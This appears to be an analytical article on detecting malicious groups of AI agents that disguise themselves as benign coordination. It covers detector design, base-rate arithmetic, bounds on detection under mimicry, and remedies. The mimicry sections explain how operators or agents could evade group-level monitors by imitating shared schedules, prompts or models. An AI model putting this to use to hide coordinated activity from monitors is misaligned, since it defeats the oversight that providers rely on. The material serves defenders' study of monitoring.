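# Malicious coordination disguised as normal coordination among AI agents

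## Why innocent agents act alike, and how malicious groups can hide among them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts through tools or accounts, for example by sending messages, placing orders, editing files or posting on a social network. Companies that host agents, and platforms where agents hold accounts, look for malicious agents partly by examining groups, because a single agent often does nothing odd. For example, four hundred accounts that post the same link within ten minutes may be a campaign run by one person, even though each post is unremarkable on its own.

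Agents can also act alike for innocent reasons, which is called benign coordination whether or not anybody planned it. Often the reason is a common cause, meaning something outside the agents that makes them all do the same thing, such as a schedule, a shared prompt or a news event. An adversary who understands this can make a malicious group look like innocent agents responding to a common cause. A detector that catches the disguised group will then also catch innocent groups.

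Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from social media, where people or simple bots run the accounts. The methods carry over to AI agents fairly directly because they analyze how accounts behave, regardless of who or what runs them.

### How a group-level detector works

A group-level detector judges a set of agents or accounts together. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys 125 papers on such detectors. Most of the network-based detectors follow the same routine.

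1. Record actions. Each record holds the type of action, its target, its content and its time.
2. Link any two accounts that did the same thing within a time window, for instance reposted the same message or used the same hashtag. Researchers have set the window as short as one second and as long as a week. The link gets a weight, which may be a plain count of matches or a score that discounts popular items, because two accounts that both share an obscure post are more suspicious than two that share a viral one.
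3. Discard the weak links and flag the groups whose remaining links are unusually dense.

Any measurable likeness that feeds the second step (matching timing, text, tools or targets) is a coordination signal.

The hard part of the third step is deciding how much similarity is unusual. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, kept the 1 percent of links with the highest similarity and treated the accounts they connected as coordinated. A rule like that will label some accounts as coordinated in any dataset, even if none are. The alternative is a null model, which describes what the data would look like without coordination of the kind being tested for. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) builds one by shuffling the connections between users and activities, and uses it to give each observed similarity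 a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a similarity at least that strong.

The field has no agreed null model, which Mannocci and colleagues criticize, and the choice affects results. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) compared several null models on 26 labelled information operations, which are covert manipulation campaigns. The models that attributed less to chance gave less accurate probabilities but separated coordinated pairs from ordinary ones more strongly. With any of these models, a small p-value is evidence against chance, but not against a common cause unless the null model includes that cause.

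### Where innocent likeness comes from

Shared tools are one reason innocent agents act alike. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested language-model agents that worked on their own tasks and used a common memory store without being told it was shared. In 215 test worlds, a listing showed an agent an entry by another agent, and in 213 of those, one agent went on to read another's entry. In a second implementation, this happened in 280 of 286. These reads don't establish that the agents meant to coordinate, but the agents would look like collaborators in an access log.

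Schedules do the same to timing. Suppose two hundred firms each tell an invoicing agent to run at midnight on the first of the month. Two hundred agents then call the same payment service within seconds of each other, and no firm knows that the others exist. (Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a real case of agents on shared schedules.)

Agents given the same prompt tend to produce similar content. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. An analyst who found six hundred accounts posting river metaphors would probably suspect, wrongly, that they were working from a template.

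Running on the same underlying model also makes agents more alike. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models. They turned each answer into a vector and compared vectors by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two answers to the same prompt scored 0.857 on average when they came from the same model, 0.750 when they came from different models and 0.657 when they came from different people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than answers from different models.

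Some of this similarity comes from the model and some from the shared prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between different models, and two Qwen models gave the identical motto for a social media page. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the comparison lacked a human baseline, and that 20 to 32 percent of same-prompt answer pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. The newer study does include human answers, though only about three per prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts score around 0.11, using the same method of turning text into vectors. So, very roughly, and across two different sets of prompts, the shared prompt accounts for most of the similarity, being a language model adds about 0.09, and being the same model adds another 0.11. That last increase matters for a detector,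 because agents on one popular model will look more alike than any crowd of people its designers tuned it on.

Models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Matching errors are therefore much weaker evidence of copying between language models than between students, and perhaps getting weaker, since the more accurate models in the study shared more of their errors.

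Finally, many agents may react to the same event. For example, when a vendor publishes a security patch, thousands of maintenance agents fetch the same file within minutes. The shared model makes this worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why using the El Farol problem, in which everybody wants to visit a bar but not on a crowded night. If each agent flips its own coin, their choices are independent, even when all the coins have the same bias. But if the agents reason alike from the same history, their choices become correlated and they turn up together without needing to exchange messages.

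### Coordination or correlation

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how the methods human institutions use against cartels (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance) might apply to AI agents. It calls telling coordination from correlation the "fundamental challenge" of monitoring, because shared training data, similar architectures and common features of the environment can all produce false signals of coordination. Investigators of a human cartel may find minutes of a meeting, but agents that act alike may never have communicated at all. Strict monitoring then punishes useful cooperation, while lax monitoring misses harmful coordination. Telling the two apart would require a baseline of honest behaviour for each domain, but in new uses of AI nobody may know what honest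 behaviour looks like.

Idowu and colleagues argue for this but ran no detector to test it. Their argument fits the measurements above, which also bear on two remedies in their paper. The first is to replay an episode with communication between the agents disturbed or partly removed, and check whether the coordination persists. If it vanishes, the agents were probably relying on the channel, but if it persists, the explanation could be either a common cause or a plan that an operator gave every agent beforehand. The second remedy is to mix agents that run on different models, to make collusion harder. This should also reduce innocent similarity, but only partly, since Davey and colleagues found that changing the model lowers similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, which is still well above the level for people.

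### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

A detector that could rule out every common cause would still flag many groups that coordinate without doing anything wrong. Coordination means that accounts act together, inauthenticity means that they misrepresent who they are, and harm depends on the consequences. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harmfulness as separate dimensions, and there are real examples of every combination. State-backed trolls are fake and harmful. Some hate groups cause harm under their own names. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from their governments, which makes them inauthentic by this definition, but the researchers judge them largely harmless. Fans who promote a singer together are neither fake nor harmful.

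Platforms have to decide which kinds of coordination to prohibit, and their rules differ. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave the seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

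*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) drew on 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote and analysed the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most. It scored each pair of accounts by how much their retweets overlapped, giving less weight to popular posts. It then raised the similarity threshold step by step to see which communities held together. A fixed cut-off of 0.9, which earlier work had used, would have left only six links in the entire network. The large Labour and Conservative communities each had a tight core surrounded by many loosely linked accounts. The most coordinated communities were small. One campaigned for women hurt by changes to the state pension age, another protested against a tax measure called the loan charge, and a third attacked Labour over antisemitism.

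The study offers some evidence, but no proof, that the pension campaigners were genuine. The share of their accounts that Twitter had suspended fell as coordination rose, which Nizzoli and colleagues think "might indicate" an authentic grassroots initiative. Automation scores barely changed with coordination in any community, although the loan charge protesters scored higher than the rest throughout. The method does not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination, and Nizzoli and colleagues do not claim that it does. The results still give reason to worry about flagging the densest groups first, because in the national election they studied, that policy would have started with activists.

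### Mimicry

In mimicry, an adversary shapes a malicious group's activity so that its coordination signals match those of benign coordination. The adversary makes the agents' similarity look innocent rather than hiding it.

Mimicry differs from two older ways to evade detection. An adversary can split an attack into pieces that are each too small to set off an alarm, or add random noise to timing and wording so that the agents resemble each other less. Idowu and colleagues mention that agents might learn to add noise on their own. Splitting and noise both weaken the signal, and a more sensitive detector may recover it. Mimicry leaves the signal strong but makes it ambiguous, so increasing sensitivity alone mostly flags more innocent groups.

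Total variation distance is the usual measure of how well malicious groups are disguised. It compares the distribution of signals from malicious groups with the distribution from benign groups that coordinate, and equals the largest difference in the probability that the two give to the same event. At a distance of 0 the distributions are identical, so no detector that relies on those signals can do better than guess, while at 1 they are fully separable. Testers examine the range in between with hard benign cases, which are innocent examples they pick because they resemble an attack.

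The disguise limits when a malicious group can act. For example, the group has to act at midnight if it is imitating agents on a midnight schedule, or wait for news if it is imitating a reaction to news.

### A provider with 100,000 groups

In this hypothetical example, a provider monitors 100,000 groups of agents using a detector that works fairly well against groups that do not disguise themselves. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

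| Term | Meaning | Value | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | share of all groups that are malicious | 0.1% | 100 of 100,000 |
| Benign coordination share (c) | share of benign groups that show coordination signals | 5% | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| False-positive rate (α) | share of benign groups that the detector flags | 1% | 999 of 99,900 |
| Detection power, or recall | share of malicious groups that the detector flags | 80% | 80 of 100 |
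| Precision | share of flagged groups that are malicious | 7.4% | 80 of 1,079 |

When malicious groups are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of malicious groups and mistakenly flags 1 percent of benign ones. If 100 of 100,000 groups are malicious, it correctly flags 80 groups and mistakenly flags 999, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. If 1,000 were malicious, it would correctly flag 800 and mistakenly flag 990, raising its precision to about 45 percent.

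A provider with a limited number of reviewers will usually fix α in advance to limit false alarms. Here that limit is 999, but 4,995 benign groups show coordination signals. Flagging every group with these signals would produce five times the allowed number of false alarms, with a precision of at most 2 percent. The provider therefore has to choose among the coordinating groups, using whatever differences remain between malicious and benign ones. Malicious groups use mimicry to remove those differences, and the larger c is relative to α, the fewer disguised groups the provider can catch.

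## The limit that benign coordination sets on detection

Long before anyone deployed AI agents, computer security researchers explained why most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Their explanation applies even to malicious groups that don't try to hide, and mimicry of normal coordination adds a separate limit on detection.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. He wanted to know how often an alarm from such a program would be real, which is its precision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision from three numbers:

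precision = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so even a small α can make the second share much larger than the first.

Axelsson considers a site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Prevalence, which he calls the base rate, is therefore 20 in a million. If the detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, its precision is about 66 percent. If it catches only 70 percent of break-ins, precision falls to 58 percent. But if it catches them all and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent. Axelsson counts in blocks of ten records, which makes this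 100 false alarms and two real ones a day.

So the false-positive rate matters much more here than the share of attacks caught. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties who could tolerate half the alarms being false. He thought this was generous, because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would already distrust a device with that many false alarms. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, and he acknowledged that his base rates were subjective. Still, several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example allowed. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that researchers still did not clearly understand what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

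The same arithmetic applies to detectors for AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random innocent case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) At its working threshold, it caught 77 percent of hijacked sessions and flagged 19 percent of innocent ones. If attackers hijacked 2 percent of sessions, its precision would be 7.6 percent, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, its precision would be about 80 percent.

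In most published tests, attacks are common enough to make a detector look more precise than it would be where attacks are rare. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, does calculate precision. Its best monitor catches 95.4 percent of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent, which gives a precision of about 60 percent at what the paper calls "realistic base rates". The base rate it uses is 8.1 percent, taken from the benchmark's own test set. With the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would be about 15 percent at a base rate of 1 percent, and below 2 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

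Precision also depends on the mix of innocent sessions. If attacks made up 2 percent of sessions, the simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would have a precision of 11.7 percent when all innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were hard benign cases. The attackers in that study did not adapt to the detector.

### Perfect imitation

Axelsson's remedy is to lower the false-positive rate. This does not work against a malicious group that perfectly imitates innocent ones, because any change that keeps a detector from flagging the innocent groups also keeps it from flagging the malicious one.

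The derivation below uses only standard definitions. Let c be the share of benign groups that coordinate, and let q be the fraction of those groups that the detector flags.

1. The false-positive rate counts every benign group that the detector flags, including the coordinating ones. So α ≥ c × q.
2. If malicious groups come from the same distribution as coordinating benign groups, the detector flags both at the same rate. So power = q.
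3. Together these give α ≥ c × power, or

power ≤ α/c

The ratio α/c is the highest false-positive rate the provider can accept among benign groups that coordinate. In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 groups, α was 1 percent and c was 5 percent, so α/c is 20 percent. The detector in that example caught 80 of 100 undisguised malicious groups. If all 100 imitated coordinating benign groups perfectly, no detector using the same signals could catch more than 20 of them within the same false-positive limit.

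This bound does not depend on how common malicious groups are. If they were a hundred times more common, precision would improve, but the provider would not catch a larger share of them.

Khilar (2026) proves a closely related result in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Khilar considers a campaign that uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it, and measures detection by week rather than by group. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of five, independently of everything else that week. Then a test that raises a false alarm in at most 1 percent of innocent weeks can catch the campaign in at most 5 percent of the weeks in which it runs. Khilar traces the argument to research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking data. The paper is a preprint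 by a single independent researcher, but the proof is two lines long and does not depend on the paper's experiments.

### How few groups a provider can catch

In this example, a provider again monitors 100,000 groups, of which only 10 are malicious. It can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, or about 100 false alarms. The table gives the most it can catch for different amounts of benign coordination. The last row uses the formula for imperfect imitation, explained below.

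| Benign coordination share (c) | Innocent look-alikes | Total variation distance (TV) | Highest possible power | Expected catches, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 20,000 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 20% | about 20,000 | 0.3 | 30.5% | 3.05 |

If a fifth of benign groups coordinate, the provider would have to repeat the exercise on twenty fresh sets of groups to expect to catch one malicious group, and it would raise about 2,000 false alarms in the process. If one benign group in a hundred coordinates, the provider can expect to catch one of the ten malicious groups. If only one in a thousand coordinates, the budget is large enough to flag every look-alike, so it no longer limits detection. The provider then catches all ten malicious groups but also raises a hundred false alarms, so precision is about 9 percent.

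Under perfect imitation, the provider may as well choose among the coordinating groups by lottery. Suppose it flags some fraction of them, using any rule it likes. The rule picks up the same fraction of the malicious groups and of the innocent look-alikes, so the fraction cancels out of Bayes' rule:

precision = π / (π + (1 − π) × c)

With 10 malicious groups in 100,000 and c at 20 percent, this comes to about 0.05 percent. Roughly 20,000 groups coordinate and 10 of them are malicious, so each flag has about one chance in 2,000 of being right. Flagging groups that don't coordinate would only lower the figure.

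A stricter threshold does not help either. If the provider allows 10 false alarms instead of 100, expected catches fall from 0.05 to 0.005 and precision stays the same. In Axelsson's example, by contrast, cutting false alarms a hundredfold raised precision from 2 percent to 66 percent.

Coordination is still useful evidence for the provider. A group picked at random from all 100,000 has a 0.01 percent chance of being malicious, and picking only from coordinating groups makes that five times as likely. When malicious groups are rare, the gain is about 1/c, so it shrinks as benign coordination becomes more common. For half of the flags to be right under perfect imitation, there could be no more than ten benign groups that look like the malicious ones, because there are only ten malicious groups.

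The problem also appears, in a milder form, in real data on operations that were not imitating anyone's timing. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* found groups of accounts more tightly linked than chance would predict in nearly every dataset, whether or not those groups were the labelled operation. In most cases, these groups were denser than the operation. When the paper pooled seven kinds of action (hashtags, links, reposts and so on), the median share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation ranged from 4 to 22 percent, depending on the null model.

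### Imperfect imitation

Few disguises are perfect. Total variation distance (TV) caps how far malicious groups and coordinating benign ones can differ in the probability of any event, including the event that the detector flags the group. The detector therefore cannot flag malicious groups at a rate that exceeds q, its rate for innocent look-alikes, by more than TV. Since q is at most α/c,

power ≤ α/c + TV

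with a ceiling of 100 percent.

The step that adds TV is well known. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), on detecting AI-generated images, derives it from Le Cam's lemma, which gives the smallest total error that any test between two distributions can achieve. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the same kind of limit to argue that detection gets harder as language models imitate human writing more closely. Both papers compare machine output with human or real material in general, so their formulas use the false-positive rate unchanged. The formula here divides that rate by c because the comparison is only with innocent groups that coordinate.

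In the example with c at 20 percent, a distance of 0.3 raises the ceiling from 0.5 to 30.5 percent, or about three of the ten malicious groups, and nearly all of the new ceiling comes from flaws in the disguise.

A detector can fall far short of the ceiling. Suppose three in ten malicious groups make a mistake that no innocent group makes, and the other seven are indistinguishable from innocent ones. The distance is 0.3, and the provider can catch three groups with no false alarms. Now suppose each group gets a suspicion score that follows a bell curve, and malicious groups score 0.77 standard deviations higher on average than innocent look-alikes. The distance is again 0.3, but a threshold that flags only 0.5 percent of the look-alikes catches about 3.6 percent of the malicious groups. With ten malicious groups and 20,000 look-alikes, the provider would catch about a third of one malicious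 group on average and raise 100 false alarms.

So a provider that knows only the distance doesn't know whether to expect three catches or almost none. It also needs to know whether the malicious groups do things that innocent groups hardly ever do, or just do ordinary things a bit more often. Small differences in how often groups do ordinary things are nearly useless under a strict limit on false alarms, at least in a single look. They may become useful with longer observation because, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues, the distance grows as a detector collects more samples from the same source.

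### How far the assumptions hold

Imitation is perfect only in the signals that the detector reads. Two groups may match in timing and wording but differ in how they pay, what network they use or what happens to the files they touch. If the detector records none of this, the distance between the groups is zero in its data, even though they are easy to tell apart by other means. Adding a signal can never reduce the distance, because the detector can ignore it. The bound therefore applies only to a particular set of signals, which a provider can change.

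A bigger practical difficulty is that hardly anybody knows c. The figures of 5 and 20 percent used so far are invented. Khilar comes closest to a measurement, using public logs of ChatGPT conversations and treating each internet address as an account. Khilar measured a related quantity, which is how strongly accounts' topics moved together within a week compared with the same data after shuffling. The ratio was 1.14 in the first period, barely more than chance, and 2.22 in a later period, or 3.06 with a different method of turning text into numbers. These logs came from consumer chat, where people ask their own questions. Nobody has published the equivalent for business agents on shared schedules and prompts, where the ratio could well be higher.

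This kind of drift either lowers detection power or raises false alarms. If c doubles from 20 to 40 percent and the provider holds its false alarms at 100, the highest possible power against a perfect imitator halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. If the provider keeps its threshold unchanged instead, false alarms among coordinating groups double. Khilar saw a similar effect when thresholds set on early weeks triggered alarms in 12 percent of later innocent weeks instead of the intended 1 percent, partly because ordinary traffic had changed.

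The value of c also depends on what counts as coordination. A provider that links agents acting within the same hour will find many more coordinating groups than one that links agents acting within the same second. The null model matters too. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* calculated whether a fast algorithm should be able to detect each operation from each kind of action. It should in 84 percent of cases when the null model kept only the overall period of activity and treated all other matching in time as suspicious, but in only 36 percent when the null model treated simultaneous reactions to a popular item as chance. Treating viral reactions as chance removes innocent groups from suspicion, but it also removes operations that spread through viral items.

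The assumption that most favours the adversary is that it knows what innocent coordination looks like. An adversary sees only its own agents and whatever is public, while the provider sees everybody's traffic. Khilar had a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users' messages. A classifier distinguished the rewrites from real messages with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, and only 7.9 percent passed as user-like. A stronger model would presumably imitate users better, and the classifier had plenty of real messages to learn from, as a provider would.

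Imitating benign coordination can also make an attack much less effective. In Khilar's tests, the campaigns that evaded every detector gave the copied model at most 42 percent of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave. That figure comes from one small model and one maths benchmark, so it is only weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere. But the reason for the loss is general, since any time the adversary spends behaving like an innocent group leaves less time for the attack.

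On the other hand, an adversary may not need to know the distribution of ordinary traffic if it can relay real requests. Khilar considers accounts that pass on real customers' requests the hardest case, since their traffic might match ordinary traffic exactly, but did not simulate any. A popular model may also provide part of the disguise. Agents that run on the same model already write alike and share mistakes, so a malicious group using a popular one resembles a large innocent population without any effort by its operator.

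### What raises the limit

The most effective remedy is to give the detector a new feature, a signal that differs between malicious and innocent groups. The provider in the earlier example has 20,000 innocent look-alikes and ten malicious groups. Suppose payment records reveal when accounts registered to different customers are funded from the same source, and that this is true of six in ten malicious groups but only one in a thousand innocent coordinating ones. If the provider flags the coordinating groups with shared funding, it catches six and raises about 20 false alarms, for a precision of about 23 percent. Without the payment records, it would expect to catch only 0.05 malicious groups per 100 false alarms.

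The feature works because it is rare among benign groups that resemble campaigns, and its frequency among benign groups in general hardly matters. A feature such as "the accounts act at midnight" might be rare overall and still be useless, if the look-alikes are the groups that act at midnight. The feature also has to be hard to copy, or the adversary will copy it. Khilar likewise concludes from the week-by-week result that a lasting defence needs a real difference between campaigns and benign groups.

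In the 26 real operations, pooling different kinds of action never made an operation easy to detect unless it was already easy to detect in a single kind. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* shows that, in theory, combining M independent and equally strong kinds of action divides the strength needed in each by √M, so four kinds halve it. An operation too faint to detect in any one kind could then become detectable in all of them together. But in the real operations, accounts that matched at all typically did so in only one or two of the seven kinds, and different parts of an operation took part in different kinds. Pooling also added noise from the kinds in which the operation was weak. Several signals that all measure whether accounts act together are therefore likely to add less than one that measures something else about the group.

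Information from outside an agent's behaviour can also make behavioural signals more useful. Khilar supposed that network or payment records had already exposed 30 percent of the accounts in a campaign, and looked for other accounts whose topics moved with theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's accounts. The test was generous because Khilar tuned the thresholds on the test data and supplied the true size of the campaign. Even so, looking for accounts that resemble known members is much easier than looking for groups of accounts that resemble each other.

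A provider can also create a feature by experiment. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the provider picks the times at random, it knows what chance alone would produce, however ordinary traffic behaves. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but 82 to 98 percent of the time it also flagged an innocent team that switched to its backup accounts. A provider can therefore use the test to rule out coincidence, but not to distinguish a malicious plan from a sensible one.

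Another way to raise the limit is to search a narrower class of groups, in which fewer benign groups coordinate. The limit can be written as the number of false alarms the provider allows divided by the number of benign groups that coordinate. Suppose the provider is mainly worried about theft, and only 5,000 benign groups have access to payments, of which 250 coordinate. If the provider uses all 100 of its allowed false alarms on that class, the highest power against perfect imitators there is 100/250, or 40 percent, compared with 0.5 percent across all groups. However, it will miss any malicious group outside the class, and an adversary that can choose will hide where benign coordination is most common. Narrowing therefore works best when the attack itself requires the group to be in the class, as theft requires access to payments.

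The provider can also accept more false alarms. With c at 20 percent, raising α from 0.1 to 5 percent lifts the highest power from 0.5 to 25 percent but produces about 5,000 false alarms. This is workable only if a person or an automated system can check the alarms with little effort, using information that the detector lacked. A reviewer who looks at the same signals faces the same limit and just has more groups to guess about.

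Suppose the provider sends all 20,000 or so coordinating groups to a reviewer that has new information. To keep false alarms to 100 or fewer, the reviewer can wrongly confirm at most 0.5 percent of the innocent groups, which is α/c again. If it also recognises eight of the ten malicious groups, precision is about 7 percent. This is a demanding standard for current detectors. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 39 percent of hard benign sessions, though it judged single agents rather than groups.

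With language models, detailed review takes much less effort than it did for Axelsson's lone security officer. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model for this kind of review. A quick check scores each request, and a clustering step groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request looks suspicious, or if evidence builds up across the cluster, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This last step ran so rarely that about 99 percent of simulated traffic had negligible delay. The system caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30 percent earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time.

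Those attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces but did not try to imitate a particular kind of benign group. Their conversations were also fairly common compared with the examples above, because the tests included 10 or 100 benign conversations for each malicious one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor persisted but narrowed as the number of benign conversations grew very large.

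## What more agents and longer records add

A provider that cannot at first tell a malicious group from an innocent one can collect more evidence by measuring more of the group's agents or watching them for longer. Unless the imitation is perfect, more evidence increases the total variation distance (TV), which raises the limit α/c + TV on detection power. The size of the gain depends on whether the observations are independent, and they are not independent when the agents share a common cause.

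### Why a thousand agents can count as twenty

Suppose a provider suspects that a group of 1,000 agents is copying customer records for an outsider. It counts the records each agent opens per task and averages the counts across the group, because individual agents vary a lot. Suppose also that agents in malicious groups open more records on average than agents in innocent groups, by 0.3 of the standard deviation between individual agents.

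If agents varied independently, the average of 1,000 of them would vary little by chance. A shift of 0.3 would then be 9.5 times the standard deviation of that average (a z-score of 9.5). A provider that sets its threshold to flag one innocent group in 1,000 (a z-score of about 3.1) would catch almost every malicious group.

But innocent agents on the same schedule get busy on the same days, so their counts rise and fall together. Let ρ be the average correlation between the counts of two agents in a group, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move in lockstep. The variance of an average over n agents then contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. From these, *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations whose average would vary just as much:

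effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the denominator is about 51, so 1,000 agents provide as much information as about 20 independent ones. The z-score falls from 9.5 to 1.3, and the same threshold catches only about 4 percent of malicious groups.

Adding agents does not help much, because averaging cancels the quirks of individual agents but not the effect of a busy day, which they all share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that when ρ is positive, the variance of the average does not shrink to zero, however large n becomes. The effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so even a million agents would leave the z-score at 1.3.

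A provider that overlooks the correlation will also raise too many false alarms. If it calculates z-scores as though the 1,000 agents were independent, it will flag about a third of innocent groups instead of one in 1,000.

### How correlated language models are

The same formula applies when a provider asks several language models to review a suspicious group and takes a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other, on 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

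All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with roughly 94 percent for independent judges of the same individual accuracy. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong on about one item in eleven. For a different task, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

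These correlations come from models that classify items, so they are little evidence of how strongly the timing or workload of working agents is correlated. A provider would have to measure that on its own traffic, with the relevant number of agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that language-model agents conform when they interact, and treats ρ as changing with team size. A correlation measured among ten agents may therefore not hold for 1,000.

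### Removing a known common cause

If the provider knows why innocent agents move together, it can remove that cause from the data before it tests the group. Statisticians call this conditioning on the cause. For a shared schedule, it works like this:

1. Record which agents follow the schedule and when it gives them extra work.
2. Estimate how much the schedule changes the count, using other agents that follow it.
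3. Subtract the estimate from each agent's count and test what remains.

Suppose this lowers ρ from 0.05 to 0.001. The effective sample size of the 1,000 agents rises from about 20 to about 500, and the z-score rises from 1.3 to 6.7. The provider again catches nearly every malicious group at the same threshold, without observing more of the group's agents.

Step 2 needs a large comparison set. Any error in the estimate shifts all 1,000 agents by the same amount, so it acts as a new common cause. If the comparison agents are otherwise independent, a set of m leaves a correlation of about 1/m. The provider therefore needs about 1,000 comparison agents to bring ρ down to 0.001. With 20, the error would be about as large as the effect the provider wants to remove.

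The provider also needs records of schedules, prompts and tool versions, and of when each agent used them. A company that hosts agents may have the prompts and tool versions, but schedules often run on customers' own computers. A social network where the agents only hold accounts may have none of these records. If two hundred customers copy the same prompt from a public website and nobody records it, their agents remain correlated and the provider cannot tell why.

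Recording the most obvious cause of a correlation may not be enough to explain it. In Kohli's test, an obvious reason for models to fail together is that some items are hard for everybody. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty and found that difficulty alone would produce a correlation of about 0.06. The actual correlation was 0.391, so most of it came from something the data did not record. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and an independent one, or 13.5 percent with a finer measure of difficulty.

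Conditioning on a common cause also fails when the malicious agents share that cause. If a malicious group runs on the same midnight schedule as innocent agents, subtracting the schedule's effect also removes the group's midnight burst. The provider can then detect the group only by what it does beyond the schedule. Worse, the common cause may itself be the attack, for example when somebody plants instructions in a prompt that many agents receive. If the provider treats all behaviour caused by the prompt as innocent, it will miss the attack.

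### Watching for longer

A longer record can help where more agents do not, if the common cause changes over time. For the same 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.05, one week gives a z-score of 1.3. If the busy days affect each week's average independently, 25 weeks raise the z-score by a factor of √25 to about 6.6, nearly as much as the provider gained by conditioning on the schedule. But if the cause stays the same, as with a prompt that nobody changes, every week's average is off in the same direction and more weeks do not reduce the error.

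For this reason, repeated observations of one agent can add almost no information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123, if the correlation stayed the same.

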